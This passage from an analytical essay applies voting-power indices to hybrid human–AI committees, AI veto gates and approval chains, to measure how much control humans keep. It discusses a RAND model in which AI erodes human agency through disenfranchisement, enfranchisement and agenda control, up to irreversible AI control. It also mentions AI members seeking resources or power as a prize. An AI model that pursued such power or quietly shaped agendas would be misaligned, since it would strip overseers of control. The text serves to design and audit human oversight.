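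The prize interpretation comes from cooperative game theory, the study of players who can make binding agreements and divide what they win. Shapley's 1953 value estimates what each player in such a game can expect to receive, and the Shapley–Shubik index applies it to voting. Shapley wrote that in these games "the acquisition of power is the payoff". Coleman objected that most committees have no spoils to divide, but he made an exception for party conventions that nominate a candidate, because the delegations that backed the winner may expect rewards.

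Influence can also have a price, based on the value of changing a decision. Felsenthal and Machover imagine someone who will gain £1 million if a proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and who knows nothing about how the members will vote. To this person, control of one member's vote is worth the member's Penrose–Banzhaf power multiplied by £1 million. The purchasing committee passes 3/8 of all vote combinations, so the expected result without buying a vote is a loss of £250,000. Controlling A1's vote and always voting yes raises the chance of passing to 1/2 and the expected result to zero, so the vote is worth £250,000. H1's vote is worth £750,000, since it raises the chance of passing to 3/4.

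No one divides a prize in this example, and the buyer's gain does not depend on whether A1 is on the winning side. If A1 voted no and the proposal passed anyway, the buyer would still collect £1 million.

### Is the distinction sound?

In *I-Power and P-Power*, Turnovec, Mercik and Mazurkiewicz argue that Felsenthal and Machover judge the Shapley–Shubik index by its origin. A member's score is the probability that the member is the pivot when all orderings are equally likely, and this definition involves no prize. They also show that the Banzhaf index can be used to divide the winnings in a cooperative game. In their view, if one index measures prize power then so does the other, and both can measure influence equally well.

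Turnovec and colleagues are right that the formula alone doesn't settle what a score means. Straffin's result supports them, and Felsenthal and Machover concede that it turns the Shapley–Shubik index into a measure of influence. Turnovec and colleagues are less convincing when they suggest that the power of the committee as a whole comes from its authority to decide and may not depend on the quota at all. A measure of human control has to reflect the veto that every member of the five-seat panel gains when the panel moves from majority voting to unanimity. Coleman's power to prevent action rises with that change, while the Shapley–Shubik scores, like the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf ones, stay at 1/5.

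There is little evidence from real committees. Felsenthal and Machover cite Dennis Leech's study of companies with a few very large shareholders and many tiny ones, which found that the large shareholders' Banzhaf scores matched expert opinion about their real power much better than their Shapley–Shubik scores did. De Raaij and colleagues say it is contentious which index the evidence supports.

The Shapley–Shubik index has alternatives even as a measure of prize power. It is derived from Shapley's conditions rather than from a theory of how people bargain. Felsenthal and Machover say that no convincing general theory of bargaining exists for more than two players, and they suspect that prize power may have no consistent mathematical form. Napel describes one alternative, the nucleolus. A coalition's dissatisfaction is what it could win minus what it receives, and the nucleolus divides the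 prize to make the largest dissatisfaction as small as possible. On the purchasing committee, the nucleolus gives H1 the whole prize. H1 needs only one partner, so if A1 asks for a share, A2 can offer to join for slightly less, and the bidding continues until neither gets anything. According to Napel, bargaining models support the nucleolus when a committee votes on how to divide money, and a study of the EU is consistent with those models.

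Manfred Holler's public good index drops the assumption that the winners must divide the prize. If they build a lighthouse, each of them can use all of it. The index counts how many minimal winning coalitions each member belongs to and rescales the counts to add up to one. It leaves out winning coalitions with members who are not needed, because those members could enjoy the benefit without contributing. H1 belongs to both minimal winning coalitions on the purchasing committee and each AI system belongs to one, so the scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

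This index can rank a member with more votes below one with fewer. In Napel's example, [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], the member with 20 votes belongs to two minimal winning coalitions and each member with 15 votes to three. If a human held the 20 votes and an AI system held 15, the index would give the AI system more power, although the human could replace the AI system in any winning coalition without making that coalition lose. Felsenthal and Machover treat this as a defect. Braham and Steffen report that Holler and others accept such results as a fact about power if the story behind the index is reasonable.

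The lighthouse story has a more basic problem for anyone interested in control. If the benefit is truly public, members who voted against the lighthouse can use it too. Belonging to the winning coalition then brings no special reward, so members have reason to care only about whether the proposal passes, which is a matter of influence power.

### What could an AI member win?

A member has prize power only if a vote produces something that the winners can divide and the losers do not get, and if members can make deals and keep them. An AI system could bargain in this way on someone else's behalf, but it would then be hard to say whose power the score measures.

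Suppose the purchasing committee divides a budget of $6 million among three departments, and each member bargains for one of them. Under the Shapley–Shubik index, H1's department can expect $4 million and each of the others $1 million. If A1 bargains for the logistics department, the department's $1 million goes to the people who run logistics. The prize power belongs to that department, so counting the $1 million as an AI system's share of power would be a mistake. The score would be the same if a human negotiated in A1's place.

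An AI system that votes on behalf of small shareholders is in a similar position. A bidder who paid extra only to shareholders who supported a takeover would be offering a prize, but any payment the AI system negotiated would belong to the investors. An ordinary dividend is not a prize in this sense, because it goes to every share of the same class regardless of how its owner voted.

The developer of an AI member usually has a different kind of interest. If it charges a fixed fee, its income doesn't depend on how the AI system votes. If the committee is deciding whether to renew the developer's contract, the developer gains from renewal even if its system votes no. The buyer in Felsenthal and Machover's example is in the same position. If renewal is worth £1 million to the developer and refusal costs it £1 million, a guaranteed yes from A1 is worth £250,000. The committee needs A1's Penrose–Banzhaf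 power to judge how serious the conflict of interest is.

An AI system could win something for itself only if it could keep or use what it won, such as computing time or authority over later decisions, and had an objective that more of these would serve. An AI system with interests of its own, like the imagined Emma, might meet both conditions. So might one with no inner life, if its developer had set it a target that extra resources helped it reach. A committee voting on which member would control next year's purchasing would come close to Shapley's case, in which power itself is the prize.

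Felsenthal and Machover's distinction suggests a way to check how an AI member behaves. A member who votes on the merits of a proposal has no reason to change sides when the quota changes, but a member who is after a prize may well do so, because the quota affects how much its support is worth to the others. An auditor could present an AI system with the same proposal several times, varying only the voting rule, and see whether its vote changes. A change would be evidence of bargaining, although the auditor would first have to rule out ordinary sensitivity to wording.

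### Why control needs influence power

People usually want humans on a hybrid body to stop harmful decisions and get good ones made. If a panel approves an unsafe product, the harm reaches customers however each member voted. Human control in this sense concerns what the body does, which influence power measures.

Prize power is a poor measure of human control because a failed proposal produces no prize. A human who blocks ten dangerous proposals wins nothing in the game behind the Shapley–Shubik index. H1 scores highly for holding a veto, but under the prize interpretation that is because the AI systems must offer H1 a good deal to win anything. A safety officer who would never trade consent for a benefit still has all the influence the veto brings.

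The Shapley–Shubik index remains tempting because boards and regulators want to know what share of a decision humans control, and an index whose values always add up to one seems to provide shares. It also behaves as most people would expect when the AI system in the rule [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] takes over a one-vote seat. The system's Shapley–Shubik score rises from 11/21 (0.524) to 8/15 (0.533), whereas its normalised Penrose–Banzhaf score falls.

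But the scores add up to one because, on average, one vote is decisive, not because the members divide a stock of control among themselves. On the purchasing committee, under Straffin's shared probability, no single vote is decisive in a quarter of cases, when every member votes no. Exactly one vote is decisive in half of cases, and two are decisive in the remaining quarter. H1's score of 2/3 means that H1's vote is decisive in two-thirds of cases, including some in which an AI system's vote is also decisive. It does not mean that H1 makes two-thirds of the committee's decisions.

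## Turning members' scores into a human share

The Penrose–Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices score H1, H2 and H3 separately. A regulator who wants to know how much of the panel's power remains in human hands needs a single figure for all three, and there are several ways to derive one from their scores. On the five-seat panel, where any three votes pass a proposal, these methods give results from 25% to 100%.

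### Counting heads and adding scores

Three of the five members are human, so a headcount gives 60%. Adding the humans' normalised Penrose–Banzhaf scores or their Shapley–Shubik scores also gives 60%, because every member scores 0.2 on both indices. This agreement is no reason for extra confidence, since adding normalised scores always gives the same result as a headcount when all members have equal votes. The results differ only when the rule treats members differently. Under the amended charter, which requires two humans and one AI system, the humans' scores add up to 69% on the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index and 70% on the Shapley–Shubik index.

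Before normalising, the three humans' Penrose–Banzhaf powers add up to 3 × 0.375 = 1.125, which is too large to be a share or a probability. The sum can exceed 1 because, as on the purchasing committee, several votes can be decisive at once. In 20 of the panel's 32 vote combinations, the split is three against two, and all three votes on the winning side are decisive.

| Members on the winning side | Combinations | Decisive human votes | Decisive AI votes |
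|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Two humans and one AI system | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| One human and both AI systems | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 20 | 36 | 24 |

The figure of 60% therefore means that humans cast 36 of the 60 decisive votes. But in 18 of the 20 combinations, both human and AI votes are decisive, so changing any one of them would change the result. At least one human vote is decisive in 63% of all combinations, and at least one AI vote is decisive in 56%.

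In the other 12 combinations, the four–one splits and unanimous votes, no single vote is decisive, so nobody gets any credit in the sum. Yet if all five members vote yes, the three humans could have defeated the proposal by voting no together. Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, defend a "Recursive Measure" that gives partial credit in such cases. On the panel, a member on the winning side gets a credit of 1 in a three–two vote, 3/4 in a four–one vote and 3/5 in a unanimous one. Averaged over all 32 combinations, each member scores 0.6 instead of 0.375. The humans' portion of the total is still 60%, because the five seats are equal.

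### How much the humans settle

Another approach is to measure how often the human votes decide the result regardless of how the AI systems vote. On the panel this happens only when all three humans agree, which has a probability of 2/8 = 1/4 if each votes by coin toss. When the humans split two against one, the AI systems' votes determine whether the human majority gets its way. So the humans alone decide 25% of cases, the two AI systems alone decide none, and the remaining 75% depend on both groups and can't be assigned to either.

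The 75% is also a standard measure of the AI systems' influence as a group. *Influence of a Set of Variables on a Boolean Function* (2021) credits the computer scientists Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial with the first definition of this kind. A group's influence is the probability that the outcome is still undecided after everyone outside the group has voted at random. By this definition the AI systems have an influence of 3/4, and the humans have an influence of 1 because the two AI votes alone never decide the outcome.

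If A1 and A2 both want a proposal to pass, it passes unless all three humans vote no, so they succeed with probability 7/8. In a larger body, a small minority can do even better. Suppose 80 humans and 21 AI systems decide by simple majority, and the humans vote by coin toss. If all the AI systems vote yes, the proposal needs only 30 human votes and passes about 99% of the time, although humans hold 79% of the seats.

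No decision rule removes the problem entirely. In 1988, Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Nathan Linial proved that in yes/no votes some small fraction of the members can almost always force one particular outcome, and that this fraction shrinks towards zero as the body grows. *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) proves a similar result for members who can send any kind of message, such as a score out of a thousand. The group's size is at most of the order of $n/\sqrt{\log n}$ in a body of $n$ members. Both theorems guarantee only that such a group exists, and it need not consist of the AI members.

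### How often the AI members reverse the humans

The overruling rate is how often the AI members' votes reverse what the human majority would have decided. On the panel, this happens when the humans split two to one (probability 3/4) and both AI systems side with the lone human (probability 1/4), so the rate is 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, or about 19%. In half of these cases the panel adopts a proposal that most of its humans opposed, and in the other half it rejects one that most of them supported.

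The panel's 19% rate should be compared with 50%, not 100%, because an AI system that decided everything would disagree with the human majority only half the time if all votes were still coin tosses. This puts the panel three-eighths of the way from no overruling to complete AI control.

The rate should count only cases in which different AI votes would have let the human majority prevail. Under unanimity, a proposal that only two of the three humans support fails however the AI systems vote, because the third human blocks it. That leaves the cases where all three humans vote yes and at least one AI system votes no, which have a probability of 1/8 × 3/4 = 3/32.

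An auditor can calculate the overruling rate from the charter alone and count actual reversals once the body has a voting record. This makes the rate easier to explain to a board than an index score. But it treats the human majority's position as the position of all the humans, so a case where H1 and H2 outvote H3 with an AI system's help counts as full human success.

### When the humans vote as one

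If the three humans always vote together, they have three votes out of five and win every time. Their power as a group is then 1, and the AI systems' power is 0. A general formula treats the group as a single member. In the notation of *Coopetitive Index* (2025), which lists this as the Banzhaf version of a group value, a group $S$ with $s$ members has the weight $2^{s-n}$, so its power is

$$\psi_S = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-s}} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \big[ v(S \cup T) - v(T) \big].$$

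This is the formula for a single member's power, with the whole group in the member's place and $T$ as any coalition of outsiders. The AI systems can form four such coalitions, and each loses without the humans and wins with them, so the humans' power is 4/4 = 1. The humans can form eight, and the AI systems' joint support changes the outcome in the six where one or two humans vote yes, so the AI systems' power is 6/8 = 3/4.

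The humans can use this power by forming a caucus, a meeting before the vote in which they bind themselves to vote as their own majority decides. Every proposal then passes or fails as most of the humans wish, so the overruling rate drops to zero, and each human's power rises from 0.375 to 0.5. The drawback is that a human who is outvoted in the caucus must vote against their own judgement. If each human's view is decided by a coin toss, this happens to one of them three-quarters of the time.

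The caucus's rule also matters. Coleman observed that a coalition inside a body can raise or lower the body's power to act, depending on how restrictive the coalition's internal rules are. If the humans agree to vote yes only when all three approve, and no otherwise, their group power is still 1, but the panel passes 1/8 of proposals instead of 1/2.

Whether group power is a good measure of the human share depends on what the humans are there to prevent. If the worry is an obvious danger that every human would recognise, what matters is their ability to prevail when they agree. But people disagree about most committee business, such as budgets and appointments, and a measure that assumes they always agree overstates human control on a panel whose charter doesn't require them to vote together. *Voting in the European Union* makes a related point about parliaments, where the standard index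 takes no account of how far each party's deputies stick together in a given vote.

### Why individual powers do not add up

A group's power can be smaller or larger than the sum of its members' powers, even for the same people under two different rules.

| Rule for the panel | Each human's power | Sum for three humans | Power if they vote as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any three of five | 0.375 | 1.125 | 1 |
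| Unanimity | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |

Abizadeh and Vetta explain why a group can have more or less power than the sum of its members' power. One reason it can have less, which they take from Felsenthal and Machover, is that members who vote as one can no longer vote against each other. Under majority rule, H1's vote is often decisive when H2 and H3 disagree, and those cases disappear once the three vote together. Another reason is diminishing returns, since a fourth or fifth yes vote adds nothing to a proposal that already has three.

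Under unanimity, disagreement among the humans never helps a proposal pass. H1's vote is decisive only when everyone else votes yes, so the humans lose nothing by always agreeing, and they gain because they no longer block each other by accident. Abizadeh and Vetta give the simplest case, in which three voters who must all agree have a power of 1/4 each, or 3/4 in total. If the three always vote together, they become a single voter who decides every outcome and has a power of 1.

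The Shapley–Shubik index has the same difficulty. Abizadeh and Vetta give the example of the rule [2; 1, 1, 2, 2, 2]. Suppose two humans hold one vote each and three AI systems hold two each, so that any AI system can approve a request alone but a human needs support. Each human scores 1/20, for a total of 1/10. If the two humans vote as one, they too can approve any request, and their joint score is 1/4. Abizadeh and Vetta accept a much weaker guarantee, that a group voting as one has at least as much power as its strongest member had alone.

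Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, object both to adding scores and to merging a group into one member. Adding ignores how the members depend on each other, while merging changes the body the analyst set out to measure. In a case with the same structure as their example, payments need the signatures of H1 and A1, and contracts need those of H2 and A2. If H1 and H2 leave, both payments and contracts stop, but if H1 and A1 leave, only payments stop. Adding and merging nevertheless give the two pairs equal scores.

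Kępczyński and Skibski instead remove the group's members one at a time, score each just before removing them, and add those scores. They prove that the order of removal does not affect the total for the Shapley value and most similar measures. On the panel, with the quota fixed at three, H1 scores 1/5 among five members, H2 scores 1/4 among the remaining four, and H3 scores 1/3 among the last three. The total is 47/60, or 0.78. The same procedure gives the AI systems 1/5 + 1/4 = 0.45.

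The Penrose–Banzhaf version gives 3/8 + 3/8 + 1/4 = 1 for the humans and 3/8 + 3/8 = 3/4 for the AI systems. These totals are easier to interpret because each is twice the fall in the panel's chance of passing a proposal when the group leaves. Without the humans the chance falls from 1/2 to 0, and without the AI systems it falls from 1/2 to 1/8. However, removal is a poor measure of the power to block proposals. Under unanimity, removing any member stops the panel from passing anything, so the three humans and the two AI systems get the same total, although each member can block every proposal.

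The word "share" suggests that the AI systems hold whatever the humans do not. Among the measures so far, this is true only of headcounts and normalised scores, because they are divided by a total. The humans' group power of 1 and the AI systems' group power of 3/4 are both correct, but they add up to more than 1, so neither can be found by subtracting the other from 1. A statement such as "the human share is 60%" therefore has no definite meaning unless the measure is specified.

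The choice of measure can even change which of two charters ranks higher. The next table adds a seven-seat panel with three humans and four AI systems, where any four votes pass a proposal.

| Measure | Any three of five | Two humans and one AI system | Any four of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human seats | 60% | 60% | 43% |
| Humans' normalised Penrose–Banzhaf scores | 60% | 69% | 43% |
| Cases the humans settle alone | 25% | 50% | 0% |
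| Overruling rate | 19% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Power of the humans voting as one | 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 |

The amended charter does best on the humans' scores, the cases they settle alone, and the overruling rate. It does worst on their power as a single bloc, because three united humans can no longer pass anything without an AI vote. Every case the humans settle alone under the amended charter is a rejection, which suits a body whose humans are there mainly to block proposals.

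### Moon and Boudreaux's coalition measures

An analyst can examine coalitions instead of scoring members. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, does this with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. It analyses decisive coalitions, which are sets of members who can determine a choice if they agree. A decisive vote, by contrast, belongs to a single member. On the panel, the winning coalitions are those that can pass a proposal.

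They propose to track the distribution of decisive coalitions and the size and composition of the minimal ones. A simple way to describe the distribution on the panel is to sort the winning coalitions by how many humans they contain. Four contain all three humans, nine contain two, three contain one, and none is all AI. The minimal ones are the ten trios, of which one is all human, six have two humans and three have one.

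The average trio has 1.8 humans, or 60% of its members, the same as the human share of the panel. The distribution of humans across trios is more useful, because the three trios with a single human account for every case in which the panel adopts something most of its human members opposed.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three routes by which AI erodes human agency, and each can happen to a committee.

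In human disenfranchisement, fewer humans take part. If H3 retires and is not replaced, and the quota stays at three, four minimal coalitions remain. Two contain both humans and one AI system, and two contain one human and both AI systems. The humans' share of the normalised scores falls from 60% to 50%, but the makeup of the coalitions changes more sharply, because the only all-human coalition is gone.

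In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision power and so join the deciding groups. The panel could have formed this way if a committee of three humans had admitted A1 and A2, and later two more systems.

| Panel | Minimal coalitions | All human | Mixed | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans, two votes needed | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Three humans and two AI systems, three votes needed | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
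| Three humans and four AI systems, four votes needed | 35 | 0 | 34 | 1 |

Going from two AI systems to four lowers the human share of members by 17 percentage points. The coalition counts change more abruptly, because the humans can no longer pass anything by themselves and the AI systems now can.

In agenda control, AI systems shape the alternatives that reach the human decision-makers. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three routes, since people never learn about the options that an AI system leaves out. Suppose an AI system without a vote picks three of ten suppliers for the panel to consider. Even if it picked at random, the supplier that the humans would have liked best would have a 70% chance of being left out. The panel's winning coalitions and every index score would stay the same.

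An analyst could account for agenda control by treating the whole procedure, from the first draft to the final vote, as the decision rule. No supplier can then win without the screening system's approval, so the system belongs to every minimal winning coalition. The calculation is easy once the analyst knows about the screening, but the charter may not mention it.

### The end state

In Moon and Boudreaux's formal account, the erosion of agency ends with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. Writing for RAND, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse this. AI systems in control would have to choose to return power, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI systems from many institutions at once would be costly and complex.

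Abizadeh and Vetta's work on vetoes helps to interpret the formal part. When a committee has a single minimal winning coalition, each member of that coalition has a veto, and together they can pass anything they agree on. The coalition is collectively a dictator, while each member can still stop the others. But the number of minimal winning coalitions does not determine whether their members are humans or AI systems. Three humans who must all agree, with two AI systems as advisers, also form a single minimal winning coalition, and hardly anyone would call that a loss of human agency. A single minimal winning coalition is alarming only when it consists of AI systems, or when its human members merely go along with AI systems.

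Humans can also lose control long before a panel is down to a single minimal coalition. The seven-seat panel has 35 minimal coalitions, so by that count it is further from this end state than the five-seat panel, which has ten. Yet its four AI systems can already pass whatever they agree on. The composition measure is the most valuable of the three because someone who tracked only the panel's distance from a single coalition would miss this.

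Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas such as military applications and critical infrastructure. Every trio on the five-seat panel includes at least one human, but three of the ten include only one, so the panel would fail the minimum of two that the amended charter requires. The requirement should apply to minimal coalitions, because otherwise a human in a powerless seat, like Luxembourg's on the old Council of Ministers, could satisfy it just by voting yes.

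### What coalition lists and indices each detect

*Power Indices and minimal winning Coalitions* (2008) shows how to compute both indices from the list of minimal winning coalitions alone. The list cannot be recovered from the normalised scores, because changing the panel's rule from majority voting to unanimity leaves those scores the same but shrinks the list from ten coalitions of three to one of five.

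Counting minimal coalitions can also mislead because some form far more often than others. Suppose an expense claim passes if A1 approves it or if any two of the three humans do. Three of the four minimal coalitions are all human. But A1's approval alone is enough, and A1 approves half the time if everyone votes by coin toss. A1's Penrose–Banzhaf power is 1/2 and each human's is 1/4, so A1's vote is decisive twice as often as any one human's. The overruling rate is 25%, and in every such case the committee approves a claim that most of the humans voted to refuse.

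Moon and Boudreaux's measure of minimal coalition size would also show this, since the smallest coalition has one member. Size and composition are best read together, because a coalition consisting only of an AI system is very different from one consisting only of the human chair.

Coalition lists, like the indices, leave out how members behave. RAND reports that Boudreaux's group is developing "agency audits" to assess how a new model affects human decision-making. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide.

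### Two plain tests

A drafter can avoid most of the arithmetic by checking whether all the human members together form a winning coalition under the charter, meaning they can pass a proposal alone, and whether all the AI members do. If the AI members cannot win alone, the humans can defeat any proposal by voting no together.

| Rule | Humans' normalised Penrose–Banzhaf scores | Can humans pass a proposal alone? | Can anything pass without a human? |
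|---|---|---|---|
| Any three of five, two of them AI | 60% | Yes | No |
| Two humans and one AI system | 69% | No | No |
| A1 alone, or any two of three humans | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| Any four of seven, four of them AI | 43% | No | Yes |

The panel and the expenses rule both score 60%, but under the expenses rule an AI system can approve a claim that all three humans oppose. The amended charter scores highest, yet its humans cannot pass anything by themselves. The answers do not depend on any assumption about coin tosses. They also stay the same if the AI members always vote together, because the second question already assumes that they do.

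The tests don't cover cases where the humans disagree, so a charter that passes both may still have a high overruling rate. Which test matters also depends on which option needs the votes. If a proposal is to launch something risky, "no" to the second question protects the humans, since they can stop the launch. If the risky thing is already running and the proposal is to shut it down, the humans need "yes" to the first. Under the amended charter, a motion to suspend A1 would fail even if all three humans voted for it, unless A1 or A2 also did.

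## AI vetoes, human sign-off and approval chains

An AI member with a veto could block a motion to suspend it even if every other member, human or AI, voted in favour. On the five-seat panel, a veto carries more voting power than three ordinary seats, even though its holder cannot pass a proposal alone.

### One veto on the five-seat panel

Suppose the panel keeps its original three-vote threshold but gives A1 a veto. A proposal then needs yes votes from A1 and at least two of the other four members.

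A1's vote is decisive whenever at least two of the others vote yes, which happens in 11 of 16 cases. H1's vote is decisive only when A1 votes yes and exactly one of H2, H3 and A2 does, which happens in 3 of 16 cases. The same is true of H2, H3 and A2, each with respect to the other three. The humans therefore have 9 of the 23 decisive cases, and their share of the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf scores falls from 60% to 39%.

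The human members' combined share of voting power falls to 30% on the Shapley–Shubik index. H1 turns a losing coalition into a winning one only by joining third, after A1 and one other member. This happens in 12 of the 120 orderings, so H1 scores 1/10, while A1 scores 6/10.

The next table compares this veto with a veto for H1 and with a veto for both.

| | No veto | A1 has a veto | H1 has a veto | Both have one |
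|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans' normalised Penrose–Banzhaf scores | 60% | 39% | 74% | 53% |
| Humans' Shapley–Shubik scores | 60% | 30% | 80% | 52% |
| Overruling rate | 19% | 34% | 9% | 22% |
| Vote combinations that pass | 50% | 34% | 34% | 22% |
| Can humans pass a proposal alone? | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A1's veto raises the number of vote combinations in which the human majority is overruled from 6 to 11 out of 32. In 8 of those 11, A1 blocks a proposal that most of the humans support. In the other three, A1 and A2 side with one human to pass a proposal that the other two oppose. A1 still needs two other members to pass anything, so the AI systems cannot pass a proposal that all three humans oppose.

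Giving H1 a veto as well brings the humans back above half on both indices. But the humans still can't pass a proposal without A1, and the panel becomes more likely to do nothing. A drafter who wants A1 to check risky proposals could instead exempt certain motions from its veto, such as motions to suspend, audit or replace A1. The original rule would apply to those motions, so the three humans could pass them alone.

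### A gate and an override

An AI system can also hold a veto without a seat, as Vital seems to have done at Deep Knowledge Ventures. Suppose a committee of five humans decides by majority, and each proposal it passes takes effect only if an AI system also approves it.

The gate's vote is decisive when the humans approve a proposal, which they do half the time, so its Penrose–Banzhaf power is 0.5. Without the gate, each human would have power 0.375. With it, a human's vote can be decisive only if the gate also approves, which halves that power to 0.1875.

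The humans' normalised scores add up to 15/23, or 65%. That is more than the 60% they have on the original panel, even though they can no longer pass proposals by themselves. The total is high because it adds the scores of five humans. The Shapley–Shubik index gives half to the gate and half to the five humans together.

A charter can soften a veto by letting a larger majority override it. The effect depends on how many humans the override needs.

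| Humans needed to override the gate | Gate's power | Each human's power | Vote combinations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0 | 0.375 | 50% |
| Four | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 34% |
| Five | 0.469 | 0.219 | 27% |
| No override | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 25% |

If four humans can override the gate, a proposal passes with the votes of three humans and the gate, or of four humans without it. Either way it needs four of the six votes, so the rule is [4; 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. The gate's vote therefore counts exactly as much as a human's, even though the charter may call the gate a safeguard with a veto.

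If three votes can override the gate, its refusal is only advisory, because any majority that can approve a proposal can also overrule the gate. If an override takes five votes, the gate has most of the power of an absolute veto, because one human voting against the override is enough to uphold the refusal.

These figures assume that every human who supports a proposal also votes to override. A charter can make that less likely by requiring a second meeting or a written justification, or by setting a short deadline, and each of these moves the gate closer to an absolute veto. The simplest way to keep the figures accurate is to count each human vote for a proposal as a vote to override too, so that four human votes pass the proposal whatever the gate decides.

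### Three AI gates and one human signature

In an approval chain, an action must pass every check before it goes ahead. Suppose a company sends each outgoing payment through three AI gates, one each for fraud, legal compliance and budget, and then to a human for sign-off.

The payment needs all four approvals, so only one of the 16 vote combinations passes. Each vote is decisive only when the other three are all yes, which is one of their eight combinations, so the human and each gate have a power of 1/8. The human has a quarter of the total power on both the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index and the Shapley–Shubik index.

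Coleman's two measures separate what the human can and cannot do. The power to prevent action is 1, since no payment goes out if the human refuses. The power to initiate action is 1/15. Of the 15 combinations in which the payment fails, a changed human vote would rescue only the one in which all three gates approve. With no gates the figure would be 1, with one gate 1/3 and with two gates 1/7. In general, a human in a chain with $k$ gates has a power to initiate of

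$$\frac{1}{2^{k+1}-1}.$$

The human in this chain would have the same power if their approval came first, because the list of winning coalitions does not depend on the order of the checks. The company might still describe the chain as having "final human approval", which suggests that the human decides. An organisation chart is no better a guide to the human's power. Van den Brink and Steffen (2012), who study power in hierarchies, point out that people's positions alone show the authority structure but not how the organisation makes decisions. They add that the few studies that include how decisions are made all adapt measures designed for organisations without a hierarchy, such as Banzhaf's.

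Signing last does change which payments the human sees. If each gate approved half of all payments independently, seven payments in eight would stop before they reached the human, who might never hear of them. If the gates nearly always approved, almost every payment would reach the human, who would then decide far more often than the figure of 1/15 would imply. A company with this chain can truthfully claim that no payment leaves without a human signature, but not that a human decides which payments leave.

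The difference matters most when refusing to act does harm, because a human signature protects only against wrong approvals. If the chain approved product recalls instead of payments, a human who saw that a recall was urgent could not order one after a gate had rejected it.

One remedy is to send rejected cases to the signatory, with the power to overrule a limited number of gates.

| Rejections the human can overrule | Human's power | Human's power to prevent | Human's power to initiate | Each gate's power |
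|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 1 | 0.067 | 0.125 |
| One | 0.5 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| Two | 0.875 | 1 | 0.778 | 0.125 |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The human keeps the veto in every row, and being able to overrule one rejection raises the human's power to initiate fivefold. It also doubles each gate's power, because another gate's rejection is no longer enough to block a proposal. Everyone's vote is decisive more often, so the rise in the gates' scores does not mean that the AI systems gained power at the human's expense.

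### Rules with two stages

Large organisations often decide in stages. Sub-committees send recommendations to a board, and AI agents may vote among themselves before a person sees the result. Banzhaf analysed American presidential elections as a staged vote of this kind, in which a resident's power is the chance of deciding the state's result multiplied by the state's chance of deciding the election.

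Randolph, Goktas and Greenwald (2024), in *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games*, identify a condition behind this multiplication, which they say nobody had documented before. They call a voting rule balanced if, however the voters are split into two groups, exactly one group has enough votes to win. Under a balanced rule, a proposal passes in exactly half of all possible vote combinations. Simple majority with an odd number of voters is balanced. A rule that needs 60 of 100 votes is not, because if the voters split 55 to 45, neither group has enough votes to win.

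The Penrose–Banzhaf calculation assumes that each vote is a fair coin toss. If a balanced group votes this way, its decision is also a fair coin toss, so the next stage can treat it as an ordinary vote. A group that needs unanimity will nearly always decide no, so the next stage can't treat its decision the same way.

Suppose a committee has three votes, one held by a human, H1, and one by each of two panels of three AI systems. A proposal passes with at least two yes votes. If each panel decides by majority, H1's vote is decisive when the panels disagree, which has probability 1/2. An AI system's vote is decisive within its panel half the time, and the panel's vote is decisive half the time, so the system's power is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

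Now suppose each panel votes yes only if all three of its members do. A panel then approves one proposal in eight, and the chance that the panels disagree is

$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{8} \times \tfrac{7}{8} = \tfrac{7}{32}.$$

H1's power is therefore 0.219. Treating the panels as two ordinary voters would give 1/2, more than double the correct figure.

The shortcut gives the correct power for the AI systems. A system's vote is decisive within its panel when the other two approve, which has probability 1/4. The panel's vote is decisive when H1 and the other panel disagree. That has probability 1/2 however rarely the other panel approves, because H1 is equally likely to vote either way. Each AI system therefore has a power of 1/8. The shortcut is wrong only for the human, and it puts the human share of the normalised scores at 40% instead of 7/31, or about 23%.

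Both panels reject a proposal 49 times in 64, and H1's approval then cannot pass it, so H1's power to initiate action is only 1/8. But when a proposal does pass, H1's vote is nearly always necessary, so H1's power to prevent action is 7/8. The AI panels' strict rule gives H1 something close to a veto, although there is no such veto in the charter.

For unbalanced groups, Randolph and colleagues define an extended index, which counts how many of each group's coalitions win and how many lose. Each AI panel has one winning coalition and seven losing ones. H1 is decisive when one panel wins and the other loses. This can happen in 1 × 7 ways for each choice of winning panel, or 14 ways in total. Dividing by the 64 combinations of the AI systems' votes gives 7/32 again. The method is also much faster than checking every coalition. In one test, they treated the words of a review as voters on whether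 the review is positive, and a ten-word sentence took 5.8 seconds instead of 700.

Their condition is stricter than necessary, as their example from Slovenia illustrates. Voters elect local councillors, who help choose members of the National Council, who vote on legislation. Multiplying across the three stages, they find that a voter in the small municipality of Velenje has about three times the power of one in Ljubljana. They treat the council as balanced, although it has 40 members and a 20–20 tie defeats a bill, so neither half can pass a bill alone. The product is still right because balance matters only for groups whose decisions feed into a later vote. The last stage can use any rule.

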